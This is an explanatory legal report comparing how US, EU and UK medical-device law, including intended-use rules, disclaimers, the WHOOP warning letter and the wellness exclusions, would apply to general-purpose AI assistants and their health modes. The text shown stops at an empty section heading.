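# Regulating general-purpose AI assistants as medical devices: what would transfer from software rules in the US, EU and UK

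## Medical-device rules and general-purpose AI assistants

A medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Bandages, pacemakers and MRI scanners are devices, and so are some computer programs. Governments control devices more tightly than ordinary consumer goods. Depending on the risk, a maker may have to show that a device is safe and works before selling it. The maker also has to watch for harm afterwards.

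A general-purpose AI assistant is a chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, that runs on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to generate text). Its maker offers it for open-ended tasks such as drafting letters, writing code and planning trips, but people also ask it about rashes, blood tests and drug doses. Medical-device law starts from what the maker intends a product to be used for, and a general-purpose assistant has no single intended use.

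### What counts as a device

The US definition of a medical device, in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers instruments, machines, implants and similar articles whose makers intend them to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 list similar purposes. Both name software as something that can be a device, whereas the US definition mentions software only to exclude some of it.

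Software as a medical device (SaMD) has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. An app that checks a photograph of a mole for signs of melanoma is one example. Much other medical software runs a machine, such as an infusion pump, and regulators treat it as part of that machine.

Congress narrowed the US definition of a medical device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Act excluded administrative software for health facilities, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives recommendations about a patient's care. One condition for this exclusion is that a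 health professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI-enabled medical devices that starts in 1995 and now has about 1,450 entries, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. The FDA did give a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing generative app from RecovryAI in March 2026. This designation gives the company faster dealings with the agency but does not permit it to sell the app.

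### The order of control

Regulation follows much the same order in the US, the EU and the UK, starting with qualification, which means deciding whether a product is a medical device. A mole-checking app is one because its maker offers it for spotting cancer, while a phone's ordinary camera app is not, even though it takes the same photograph.

Classification then puts the device into a risk class, which largely determines how much evidence the maker needs before release. The US has three classes (I to III), while the EU and the UK have four (I, IIa, IIb and III). In the US, most class I devices need no review before release. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a 510(k) notification to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. If no such device exists, the maker can request a De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket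 approval, supported by clinical evidence. Most of the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route.

Once a device is in use, its maker must carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting safety data and acting on it. In the US, even makers of class I devices have general duties, including registering with the FDA and reporting adverse events.

If a product does not qualify as a device, it gets no class, its maker does not have to give the device regulator any evidence, and the device rules do not require anyone to report harm it causes. A regulator can also take a middle position, called enforcement discretion, by announcing that it will not enforce rules that legally apply. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers on digital health, suggested that some generative tools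 for health reminders or for tracking a chronic disease might be covered by enforcement discretion. Most of the consequences for a general-purpose assistant therefore depend on whether it is a device.

In all three places the maker answers that question first, and the regulator can disagree. The FDA is a single national agency that reviews applications itself and polices the market. The EU has no such agency for devices. Private organisations called notified bodies check the maker's evidence for every device above class I, the lowest class, and for a few within it. For most class I devices, the maker declares conformity on its own responsibility. National authorities in each member state appoint the notified bodies, investigate incidents and take unsafe products off sale.

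The UK kept that structure when it left the EU but renamed the parts. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) polices the market and appoints approved bodies, which do the work of the EU's notified bodies. Northern Ireland still follows the EU rules. So an American company selling a moderate-risk health app in the US, Germany and England deals with a government reviewer only in the US, and pays a private assessor for the other two markets.

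### The model and the product

A foundation model is a trained system that many products can run on. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that has run on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA emphasized this difference, writing that companies typically do not create foundation models for an individual product and generally do not intend them to be devices. When a company builds such a model into a product with a specific medical purpose, that product can come under FDA oversight. In the briefing's pathology example, one foundation model could support both a tool that finds tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report.

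The agency assumed that the model developer and the application developer would usually be different companies, as when a start-up rents access to another company's model. This assumption fits the largest assistants poorly. OpenAI both trains the models and runs the assistant, and it says in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that it uses "dedicated training" to improve the models behind health conversations. A company can therefore deliberately build medical skill into a model while disclaiming a medical purpose for the product built on it.

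### How many people ask about health

Press accounts tend to repeat two company figures, Microsoft's 50 million health questions a day and OpenAI's 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health. The figures aren't directly comparable because one counts questions and the other counts people.

*Health Check*, a Microsoft study of Copilot use by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, gives Microsoft's figure of 50 million as the total for its consumer products, "including Bing and Copilot", though reports often attribute it to Copilot alone. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, uses the same number for "health-related sessions", and one of its examples is a late-night search for an urgent-care clinic. The figure therefore measures health traffic in general, including web searches, and does not show how many people discussed a diagnosis with a chatbot.

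*Health Check* has better evidence on that. The researchers had an automated system sort more than half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026 by topic and intent, with no person reading them. In nearly one in five, users described their own symptoms, asked about their own test results or sought help managing their own condition. About 40% of questions were requests for information on symptoms, conditions and treatments. Another 10.9% were requests to interpret symptoms, laboratory results or scans, and 9% were about fitness and lifestyle coaching. Tolmachev and colleagues suspect that the personal share is higher than measured, since someone who asks in general terms may well have the condition. In conversations about symptoms and managing conditions, one in seven users was asking for somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent. These proportions hold for Copilot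 only, so multiplying them by 50 million would be meaningless.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) reported that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, based on the company's own analysis of de-identified conversations. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) put the daily figure at more than 40 million. These questions cover a wide range of topics, and OpenAI's examples in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) included lab results, insurance and healthier habits.

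On 23 July OpenAI raised the weekly figure to more than 300 million, from the 230 million it had still been using five weeks earlier. It did not publish a method for the new number. Either the older figure was out of date or the company had changed how it counted, so the apparent jump is a poor measure of growth.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent check for the US. A panel of volunteers shared their ChatGPT conversations with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026, and a language model sorted 3.4 million of them by subject. One in ten was mainly about health and medicine, making it the largest subject, ahead of work. Its share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. The volunteers are not a random sample of the public, but the result does not depend on a company with a health product to promote.

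### The health modes of 2026

In 2026 the companies began openly building products for this use. In January OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where a small group of users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and ask about their own data. OpenAI said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare the same month (The Next Web, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*, 2026). Amazon gave members of its primary-care chain One Medical a chatbot in late January and, Healthcare Dive reported, announced in March that all its US customers would get it.

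Microsoft followed on 12 March with *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), which describes a service that draws on more than 50 kinds of wearable device, records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, and laboratory results from the testing company Function. The service opened with a waiting list for English-speaking adults in the US and later moved to a preview for Microsoft 365 subscribers. Microsoft keeps Copilot Health data separate from the rest of Copilot. The announcement ends with a notice that Copilot Health is "not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases".

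OpenAI began with a similar separate space for health. Among people who had access to it, more than 70% of health conversations happened elsewhere, because health came up while they were planning meals or doing something else. When OpenAI opened Health to adults across the US in July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. This matters for device law because a regulator can inspect a health mode with clear boundaries fairly easily, but it is much harder to say where the health product ends once the same records can inform a restaurant recommendation.

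### Where the regulators stand

None of this activity has produced new device rules so far. *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (Digital Health Insights, March 2026) quoted an international group of researchers who had written in *Nature* that patients' use of general-purpose models for health care "represents a major gap in health policy".

So far, the FDA has only asked questions about how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its digital health advisory committee has met twice on generative AI, first in November 2024. On 18 August 2026 the agency's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from its Digital Health Center of Excellence. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, noted that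 earlier FDA papers and guidance had dealt with AI-enabled devices without setting out a comprehensive approach.

The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA said explicitly that it proposes no change of policy. The agency also left open whether the paper's ideas would fit within its current legal powers or need new ones. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions for the public on risk, evidence before release, monitoring, foundation models and AI agents. Comments closed on 19 October. The questions concern products that are already devices, so the answers would not settle whether an ordinary chat assistant is one.

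The UK has moved further, at least on paper. In September 2025 the MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert advisory body with no statutory powers. Its remit extended beyond device law to clinical practice, accountability and how health organisations govern their own use of AI. Its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), came out on 10 September 2026. The hospital doctor and general practitioner who led the work wrote in the foreword that the public had argued about how health care should use AI, but hardly about whether it should.

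Within a month, the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), which the MHRA published on 6 October. Acceptance does not itself amend the 2002 regulations, which still govern devices in Great Britain. The MHRA also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. That phase will deal with surveillance after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Later in October, FDA and MHRA officials told an industry conference in Boston about their continuing work on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

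### One assistant in three configurations

To compare the rules, suppose a company has trained one foundation model and sells an assistant that runs on it. A user's recent HbA1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, came back at 6.8%.

In configuration A, the user types the number into the general chat, which other people use for recipes and spreadsheets, and asks what it means. A line at the bottom of the screen reads "not medical advice".

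Configuration B is a health mode inside the same assistant. The user uploads the laboratory report and connects a smartwatch, and the assistant discusses the result alongside last year's tests and recent sleep and exercise data. The health mode also has a disclaimer, similar to OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

In configuration C, a different company has put the same model into an app for a diabetes clinic. The clinic gives the app to its patients, and the app explains their results and suggests treatment changes between appointments.

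Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above, and a competent model would mention that in any of the three. The FDA wrote in 2024 that it focuses its oversight on software that analyses an individual patient's data and gives that patient a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. The clinic's app clearly fits that description. The general chat can produce the same sentence about the same blood test, and whether that makes it a device depends on how each legal system determines what the company intended.

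## Establishing what an assistant is intended for

In device law, a regulator or court infers intent from evidence and doesn't have to prove what a chief executive was thinking. In the US, the FDA can consider almost any relevant evidence, including how a company built its product and what it knows about its customers. EU and UK law give most weight to what the maker tells people about the product. A line reading "not medical advice", like the one in configuration A, therefore carries more weight in the EU and UK than in the US, although it doesn't settle the matter in any of them.

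### Whose intent counts

Besides the disease-related purposes, section 201(h) covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA quotes both parts in *General Wellness* (2026), its policy on low-risk health products. A chat assistant produces text, so arguments about it are almost entirely about diagnosis and treatment.

The US regulation on establishing intent is 21 CFR 801.4. Its current text, *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. That intent can show in the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

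The first step is to identify the responsible company. This is the company that runs the assistant in configurations A and B, and the app company in C, even though someone else trained the model. Under the same regulation, an article's intended uses can change after its manufacturer has sold it, and a seller who intends a different use must supply labelling for that use. The app company is therefore responsible for the use it intends, and cannot use the general purpose of the underlying model as a defence.

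The FDA gave a cruder example when it last revised the regulation (Federal Register, 2021). The agency does not regulate silicone for industrial purposes, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected people with liquid silicone to enlarge parts of their bodies. What the operator had told those people helped establish the intended use.

### What goes into the file

The FDA proposed the 2021 revision in the Federal Register in September 2020, sorting evidence of intent into express claims, implied claims, the product's design, and the circumstances of its sale.

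Express claims are easy to identify. They include labels, advertisements, and anything else the company or its representatives say or write that presents the product for a particular use. For an assistant, a regulator would collect the launch announcement, the app-store description, the terms of service and the chief executive's interviews. Claims can also be implied by a name. The FDA's examples of suggestive names include "Chronix" and, for a device, "CardioCalm". A tab called "Health" also suggests a medical use, though less strongly than one called "Diagnosis" would.

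A product's design can be evidence of an intended use that the company's advertising doesn't mention. The FDA's examples from 2020 include a stent (a tube that holds a blood vessel or duct open) in a size that suits a different use from the declared one, and a device with diagnostic software whose stated use does not include diagnosis. The 2021 revision added the words "design or composition" to the regulation, and Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, drew attention to the phrase.

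Some manufacturers had objected that the phrase would discourage products with several possible uses. The FDA disagreed in the Federal Register, using software as an example. The agency may leave a software function out of its review if the maker has locked it, but the maker must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A general-purpose assistant has no locked functions, so anyone can ask it to interpret a blood test.

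The meaning of "design" is less clear for a language model, because the training that lets it explain a blood test also lets it explain a tax form. Each of the FDA's physical examples involves a detail that makes sense only for the undeclared use, such as the diameter of the stent, or holes in a spacer that the maker has sized for a thicker liquid than the one it mentions. By that standard, a general ability to explain numbers is weak evidence of a medical purpose. A tool for reading laboratory reports or a connection to hospital records is much stronger evidence. So is the "dedicated training" that OpenAI describes for its health conversations, because a company that wanted only a better writing assistant would have no reason to do it.

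Circumstances of sale include who the product reaches and in what setting. The FDA's examples in the Federal Register are balloons of laughing gas sold outside a rock concert, and a company that keeps delivering free samples to a doctor whose patients are outside the group the product is approved for. An AI company that pitches its general assistant to hospitals, or advertises it beside articles on diabetes symptoms, creates the same kind of evidence of intended use.

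There is no formula for weighing evidence of intended use. The FDA wrote that sometimes a single piece of evidence settles the question and sometimes several do so together. In two criminal cases over unapproved drugs, *Carlson* and *Dessart*, the trial judges told juries to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, based on all the relevant information. The *Dessart* jury was also told that conflicting evidence could override the seller's own statements.

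### When the company knows

AI companies publish figures on the medical use of their assistants, so they know a great deal about it. The regulation used to require a company to supply labelling for a purpose other than the one it offered its device for if it knew, or had notice of facts showing, that people would use the device for that purpose. Doctors may lawfully use most authorised products in unauthorised ways, and often do, so manufacturers feared that merely knowing about this would put them in breach.

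The FDA proposed to delete the sentence in 2015, but in a 2017 rule it kept a rewritten version that referred to "the totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against that version, and it never took effect. The 2021 rule removed the sentence and added a proviso. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), written by lawyers who had argued for a better rule, called the result "a modest improvement".

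Under the proviso, the FDA will not regard a company as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that others are using its device that way. According to the eCFR text, this applies only if those users are health care providers and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the device, or exempted it from premarket notification.

A general-purpose assistant meets neither condition. The FDA has not authorised it for any use, and most people who ask it about blood tests are patients or relatives. The first condition is explicit in a footnote to the 2021 Federal Register notice, under which the agency's position does not cover products "not already legally marketed as medical products" for at least one use.

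Falling outside the proviso removes a defence but does not prove intent. The company's knowledge is then considered along with the other evidence. In its 2020 proposal, the FDA went slightly further for products with no approved medical use and listed their "known use" as evidence in its own right. Its examples were DNP, a chemical people take to lose weight, and Laetrile, which people take for cancer although it has no known benefit.

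So a company with an authorised device gets more protection than a company with none. Suppose the FDA clears the clinic app in configuration C for type 2 diabetes, and doctors start using it for type 1. The app company's knowledge of this would not by itself create a new intended use. The company behind configuration A has no such protection when patients ask about either type. The difference exists because the proviso defers to the judgement of professionals using a product that already has a lawful medical use, and a patient using a chat assistant alone has neither a professional's judgement nor such a product.

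### Disclaimers and the WHOOP letter

American courts tend to reject a disclaimer that other evidence contradicts. In 1985 a federal appeals court found that products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the vendor meant people to use them as cocaine substitutes. Disclaimers also failed in *Carlson*, where a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana labeled "not for human consumption", and in *Dessart*, where the seller of prescription-drug ingredients wrote "for research only" on the website. The 2021 Federal Register notice collects these cases and many like them.

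They are poor models for an AI company in one respect, since the sellers were lying and their customers knew it. A closer match is a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), in which the FDA told the maker of a wearable fitness tracker that its Blood Pressure Insights feature was an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP had met FDA staff twice in May and had argued in a June letter that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis. It also relied on the exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

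The FDA relied partly on the company's website, which described "medical-grade health & performance insights" and daily estimates of systolic and diastolic pressure. It also relied on the feature's design, which showed a reading on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range. But its main argument was that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it. The FDA pointed out that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis either.

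WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the design. To show that the disclaimers weren't working, the FDA cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but it did not say how many people or how it knew. In the letter, customer behaviour only helped to discredit the disclaimers, after the FDA had already found intent in the company's statements and design.

Lawyers who advise device companies thought this went too far. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the approach aggressive and noted that the health secretary had told Congress less than a month earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. A warning letter is also only the agency's opinion, which no judge has tested.

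WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling, and the FDA loosened its wellness policy in January 2026. On 17 June the agency closed the case with a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), stating that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature as modified. The agency was exercising enforcement discretion. It did not decide that the feature had stopped being a device or retract its reasoning about disclaimers.

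The same reasoning would apply easily to HbA1c. A result of 6.8% is at least as closely tied to diagnosing diabetes as a blood pressure reading is to diagnosing hypertension. An AI company would have one advantage, because WHOOP's feature produced the measurement, whereas an assistant explains a number from a laboratory. But explaining what the number means for one patient is arguably closer to diagnosis than reporting it.

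### The maker's own words in the EU

Article 2(12) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's "intended purpose" by the information its maker gives in the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and the clinical evaluation (the maker's formal assessment of the clinical evidence). A regulator who wants to show that an assistant is a device has to find the medical purpose in that material. The list doesn't include the product's design or what customers do with it.

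According to Recital 19, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Regulation, software is a device when its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose. General-purpose software, such as a spreadsheet, is not a device even if people use it in a healthcare setting, for example to keep a hospital ward's drug charts.

The Court of Justice of the EU took a similar approach in 2012, in *Brain Products* (C-219/11). BioSemi sold a system for recording electrical activity in the human body, including the brain. A competitor asked the German courts to stop the sales because the system had no certification as a medical device, and BioSemi answered that it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and that otherwise nobody can require its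 certification as one.

*Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, concerned a Philips program that helps hospital doctors to prescribe. The court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if the software never acts on the body itself. Unlike BioSemi, Philips was offering its function for patient care. The court also accepted that some modules of a program can be devices while others are not. A general chat and a health mode inside the same assistant could therefore be classified differently.

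A disclaimer carries more weight under this test than under the American one because it is part of the material that defines the purpose, but so is advertising. If the launch announcement for a health mode invites people to upload a laboratory report and find out what it means for them, while the small print rules out diagnosis, the maker has given two conflicting accounts of its product, and Article 2(12) does not rank one above the other. A company that wants to rely on Recital 19 therefore has to word its advertising as carefully as its disclaimers.

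### The UK and the AI Airlock

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives, one of which both Court of Justice judgments interpreted, so the UK's starting point is much the same as the EU's. The maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material determine whether a product has a medical purpose. The MHRA has published guidance for software companies on writing the statement of intended purpose. A good statement covers what the product does, who will use it, in what clinical setting, and how its output should influence decisions.

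The most detailed UK discussion of language models and intended purpose comes from the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, in which companies and officials work through real AI products together to find where the rules are unclear. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop with people from the MHRA, the NHS, industry, universities and patient groups. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views. The PHG Foundation, which helped to run the workshop, led the drafting. The document carries a notice at the front that it is not an MHRA policy position, so it is best read as informed opinion about how the UK test ought to work.

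Delegates identified wording in a manufacturer's statement that tends to imply a medical purpose. It included verbs such as "diagnose", "screen", "assess", "analyse", "estimate" and "reduce", words for illness such as "disorder" and "syndrome", and outputs about dosage, treatment changes or the risk of a particular condition. They also recognised that no single word is decisive. "Estimate" and "reduce", for example, could describe a budgeting app. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but some delegates thought it could become medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

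They did not see an output like "You may have this disease" as a sign that the model was a device, because it leaves the decision with the user. They did see "You have this disease" as a sign, if it gave the user definitive new information. By that reasoning, an assistant that responds to the HbA1c result with "6.8% may mean diabetes, so ask your doctor about a repeat test" would not look like a device, but one that says "You have diabetes" would.

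This distinction is weaker than it looks. A careful doctor would also say "may" at 6.8%, because a patient without symptoms normally needs a second test before a diagnosis, so cautious wording can be good diagnosis. The same model can also produce either sentence, depending on how the user phrases the question. The MHRA document's own summary of existing concepts is another problem for the delegates' view, because it allows an "indicative diagnosis" to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a lay person. Direct diagnosis matters for a device's risk class rather than for whether it is a device at all, but it would be strange if "You may have diabetes" counted as diagnosis for one purpose and as harmless information for the other.

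On disclaimers, the delegates were closer to the FDA than to the Court of Justice. They thought that a maker's stated intent, or a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice", was not enough when the output was definitive, and that the test should be the product's actual functionality and risks. This would change the current law, which refers to the maker's materials.

One of the workshop's two case studies closely resembles configuration B. Numan, a digital health company, presents its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and was planning to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Delegates thought the key factor was the use of an individual's own medical data. They placed the boundary around the point where Nu starts to interpret such data, or where the company explicitly claims that Nu can manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They also warned companies against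 using names like "Clinical Companion" for products with no clinical purpose.

The delegates suggested that the maker of a product outside the rules could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the maker stops it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce the statement, but it would still be useful evidence, since a company that had publicly described its safeguards would find it awkward to run advertising that contradicted them.

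### Is known medical use enough?

The main dispute over general-purpose assistants is whether a company that knows people use its product for medical questions, or could easily foresee it, thereby intends that use.

The argument that a product's actual use can help establish its intended use begins with the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, a tobacco case from 2000, four dissenting Supreme Court justices observed that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority left the question open. A congressional report on the 1976 device law stated that the government could consider a product's use in deciding whether it was a device, and courts have sometimes done so. In 1992 a federal court in Puerto Rico considered gloves whose manufacturer denied any medical intent but whose only customer bought them for medical use. The court called the evidence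 that they were devices "overwhelming". Three years earlier, a court in Utah had relied partly on actual use to find that a hospital steriliser was a device.

There is also a practical argument, which the FDA makes repeatedly in the Federal Register. If only claims counted, a company could avoid regulation by saying nothing or by saying something untrue. AI companies are much better placed than a glove maker to know how customers use their products. OpenAI and Microsoft both publish counts of their users' health questions, and Microsoft's researchers have sorted a large sample by intent. It is hard to call a company a bystander when it has measured this use and then trained its model to handle it better.

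The opposing argument starts with the proportion of use that is medical. Every glove in the Puerto Rico case went to a medical customer, whereas about one in ten of the ChatGPT conversations in the Rutgers panel was mainly about health, and many of those would have been general questions. If known use by a minority were enough, search engines would be devices, and so would phone cameras, which patients use to photograph moles for their doctors. In the case about laughing gas outside a rock concert, the judge accepted that the buyers' intentions could be relevant, but only as evidence of the seller's.

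Foreseeability is an even weaker ground for establishing intended use. In the eCFR text, use counts when it happens "with the knowledge" of the company, but the wording does not extend to use that is merely foreseeable. The eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires a device's instructions to cover the purposes for which people commonly use it, but this duty applies only to products that are already devices. The FDA has no general rule that turns common use of other products into intended use.

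US rules also exempt makers of "general purpose articles", such as chemical reagents and laboratory equipment, from registering with the FDA (21 CFR 807.65(c)). The products must have uses that trained people generally know, and, as in the EU, makers lose this protection if they promote the products for medical use. Labeling them for medical use also ends the exemption. An AI company could argue that its assistant is the modern equivalent. The comparison is weak because the exemption covers registration rather than the definition of a device, and it assumes trained users. But it does show that the FDA already accepts that a product can have well-known medical uses without its maker owing the duties of a device company.

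The FDA has also conceded in the Federal Register that claims matter most for a product with no therapeutic effect of its own. Honey, for example, became a drug in a 1963 case because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. A cough-suppressant ingredient, by contrast, acts on the body however it is labelled. In WHOOP's case, what mattered to the FDA was that the output was useful for diagnosis, and comparing a number on a screen to honey would not have changed its view. An AI company would naturally make the same comparison for text, but an accurate explanation of an HbA1c result is useful for diagnosis too.

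In response to the FDA's August discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to use the word "device" for software functions outside the legal definition. But the discussion paper names unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). In its 2024 briefing, the FDA gave the example of a product meant to summarise a patient's appointment that might invent a diagnosis nobody had raised, making it difficult to say what the product is for.

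On balance, the companies have the better argument that knowing about medical use does not by itself establish a medical purpose. None of the cases the FDA relies on involved a product openly offered for thousands of ordinary tasks, and a rule that covered such products would have no obvious limit. The FDA has the better argument once a company acts on what it knows. If a company sees that people bring it blood tests, then builds an upload button, trains the model on laboratory results and advertises both, its knowledge helps show why it made those changes. In the US, that combination is probably enough to establish a medical purpose. In the EU and the UK, the advertisement matters more than the button or the training, because the maker's own materials define the purpose.

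### The file on configurations A, B and C

The table shows what a regulator would find, assuming the company behind A and B publishes figures on health use, as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

| Evidence | A: general chat | B: health mode | C: clinic app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | "Not medical advice"; advertised for everyday tasks | A similar disclaimer, beside promotion about understanding your own health data | Offered to a clinic for managing patients' diabetes |
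| Design | The same features for every subject | Accepts laboratory reports and smartwatch data, and compares results over time | Explains results and suggests treatment changes |
| Distribution | Anyone, for any task | People who choose a health feature | Patients, through their clinic |
| Known use | A minority of conversations | Almost entirely health | Entirely medical |

Configuration C is clearly a medical device in the US, EU and UK, because the app company states a medical purpose, designs for it and sells to a clinic. A disclaimer would not change this, since suggesting treatment changes for a named disease is treatment advice under any of the tests.

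Configuration A is probably not currently a medical device in any of the three jurisdictions. In the US, the only evidence of medical intent is the model's general competence and the company's knowledge, and neither is specific enough. In the EU, Recital 19 and *Brain Products* both support the conclusion that it is not a device. The result should be the same under current UK law, although the Airlock delegates might have disagreed if the assistant had told the user flatly that 6.8% means diabetes.

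That conclusion depends on the company saying nothing about health uses, but companies sometimes describe such uses. OpenAI has used laboratory results as an example when describing ChatGPT's health abilities. A few sentences like that, aimed at users of the ordinary chat, would make the file for A look much more like the file for B. In Europe, such statements could matter more than any change to the model.

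Configuration B is the difficult case. The FDA could make the argument it used against WHOOP, because the health mode is designed almost entirely for health questions, its promotion concerns the individual's own data, and interpreting an HbA1c result is closely tied to diagnosing diabetes. The disclaimer would carry little weight. Under US law, B probably meets the basic definition of a device, unless one of the statutory exclusions for wellness and decision-support software applies.

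In the EU, whether an assistant is a medical device depends on the wording of its promotion. "See your sleep and exercise in one place" describes a lifestyle product, while "Understand what your blood test means" describes something close to a medical purpose. *Snitem* shows that analysing one patient's data can be enough to make software a device when the maker offers the function for care. A health mode marketed in the second way is probably a device in the EU, though a company with a prominent disclaimer would have a reasonable case in court. The UK position is similar, and the discussion of Numan suggests that people close to the regulator would see interpreting personal blood results as the point where a product nears the boundary. OpenAI's choice to leave the EU and the UK out of the ChatGPT Health launch fits this reading of the law, although data-protection rules could also explain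 it.

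## Applying the wellness and decision-support exclusions

The health mode in configuration B probably meets the basic US definition of a device, so its status depends on the exclusions that Congress wrote in 2016. Two of them could apply, one for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and the other for some software that advises health professionals. Neither matters much to the general chat in configuration A, because a product that doesn't meet the device definition needs no exclusion, and failing to qualify for one doesn't make it a device.

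EU and UK law have no matching set of criteria. Lifestyle software and decision support are excluded only if they fall outside the definition of a device, and some of the results differ from those in the US.

### Wellness software in the US

Under section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is not a device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and that purpose is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. An app that plays music to help people relax qualifies for this exclusion unless its maker claims that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

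The FDA's wellness guidance of 6 January 2026 sets out a wider policy that also covers physical products and some claims that mention disease. The maker must intend the product only for general wellness, and the product must present a low risk to users and other people. The first condition is a problem for an assistant because the policy does not apply to a product with any intended use beyond wellness.

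The FDA accepts two categories of wellness claim. The first covers things like weight, fitness, stress, sleep and concentration, without referring to any disease. The second links a healthy habit to a chronic disease. The maker can say only that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and only if the link is generally accepted, for example in peer-reviewed research or official statements from medical associations. Type 2 diabetes is one of the FDA's examples, so a company could advertise that an app promoting sleep and a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes.

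These categories differ in legal status, as a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) shows. Software in the first category is not a device, while software in the second may be one, but the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over it. The difference has little day-to-day effect on a company, because in both cases it needs no FDA review before release, does not register and has no duty to report injuries to the agency.

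The FDA can end its enforcement discretion by rewriting the guidance, whereas removing the statutory exclusion would take an act of Congress. The agency rewrote the guidance in January without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes of this size.

To decide whether a product is low risk, the FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. An assistant that only produces text passes the first two tests. The third is harder to apply because the FDA's examples are all physical, such as laser burns, ultraviolet light and infection from a needle, and none involves bad advice. The Congressional Research Service noted that the revised guidance does not specifically address AI products, and that questions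 remain about generative AI in particular.

### The five disqualifying features

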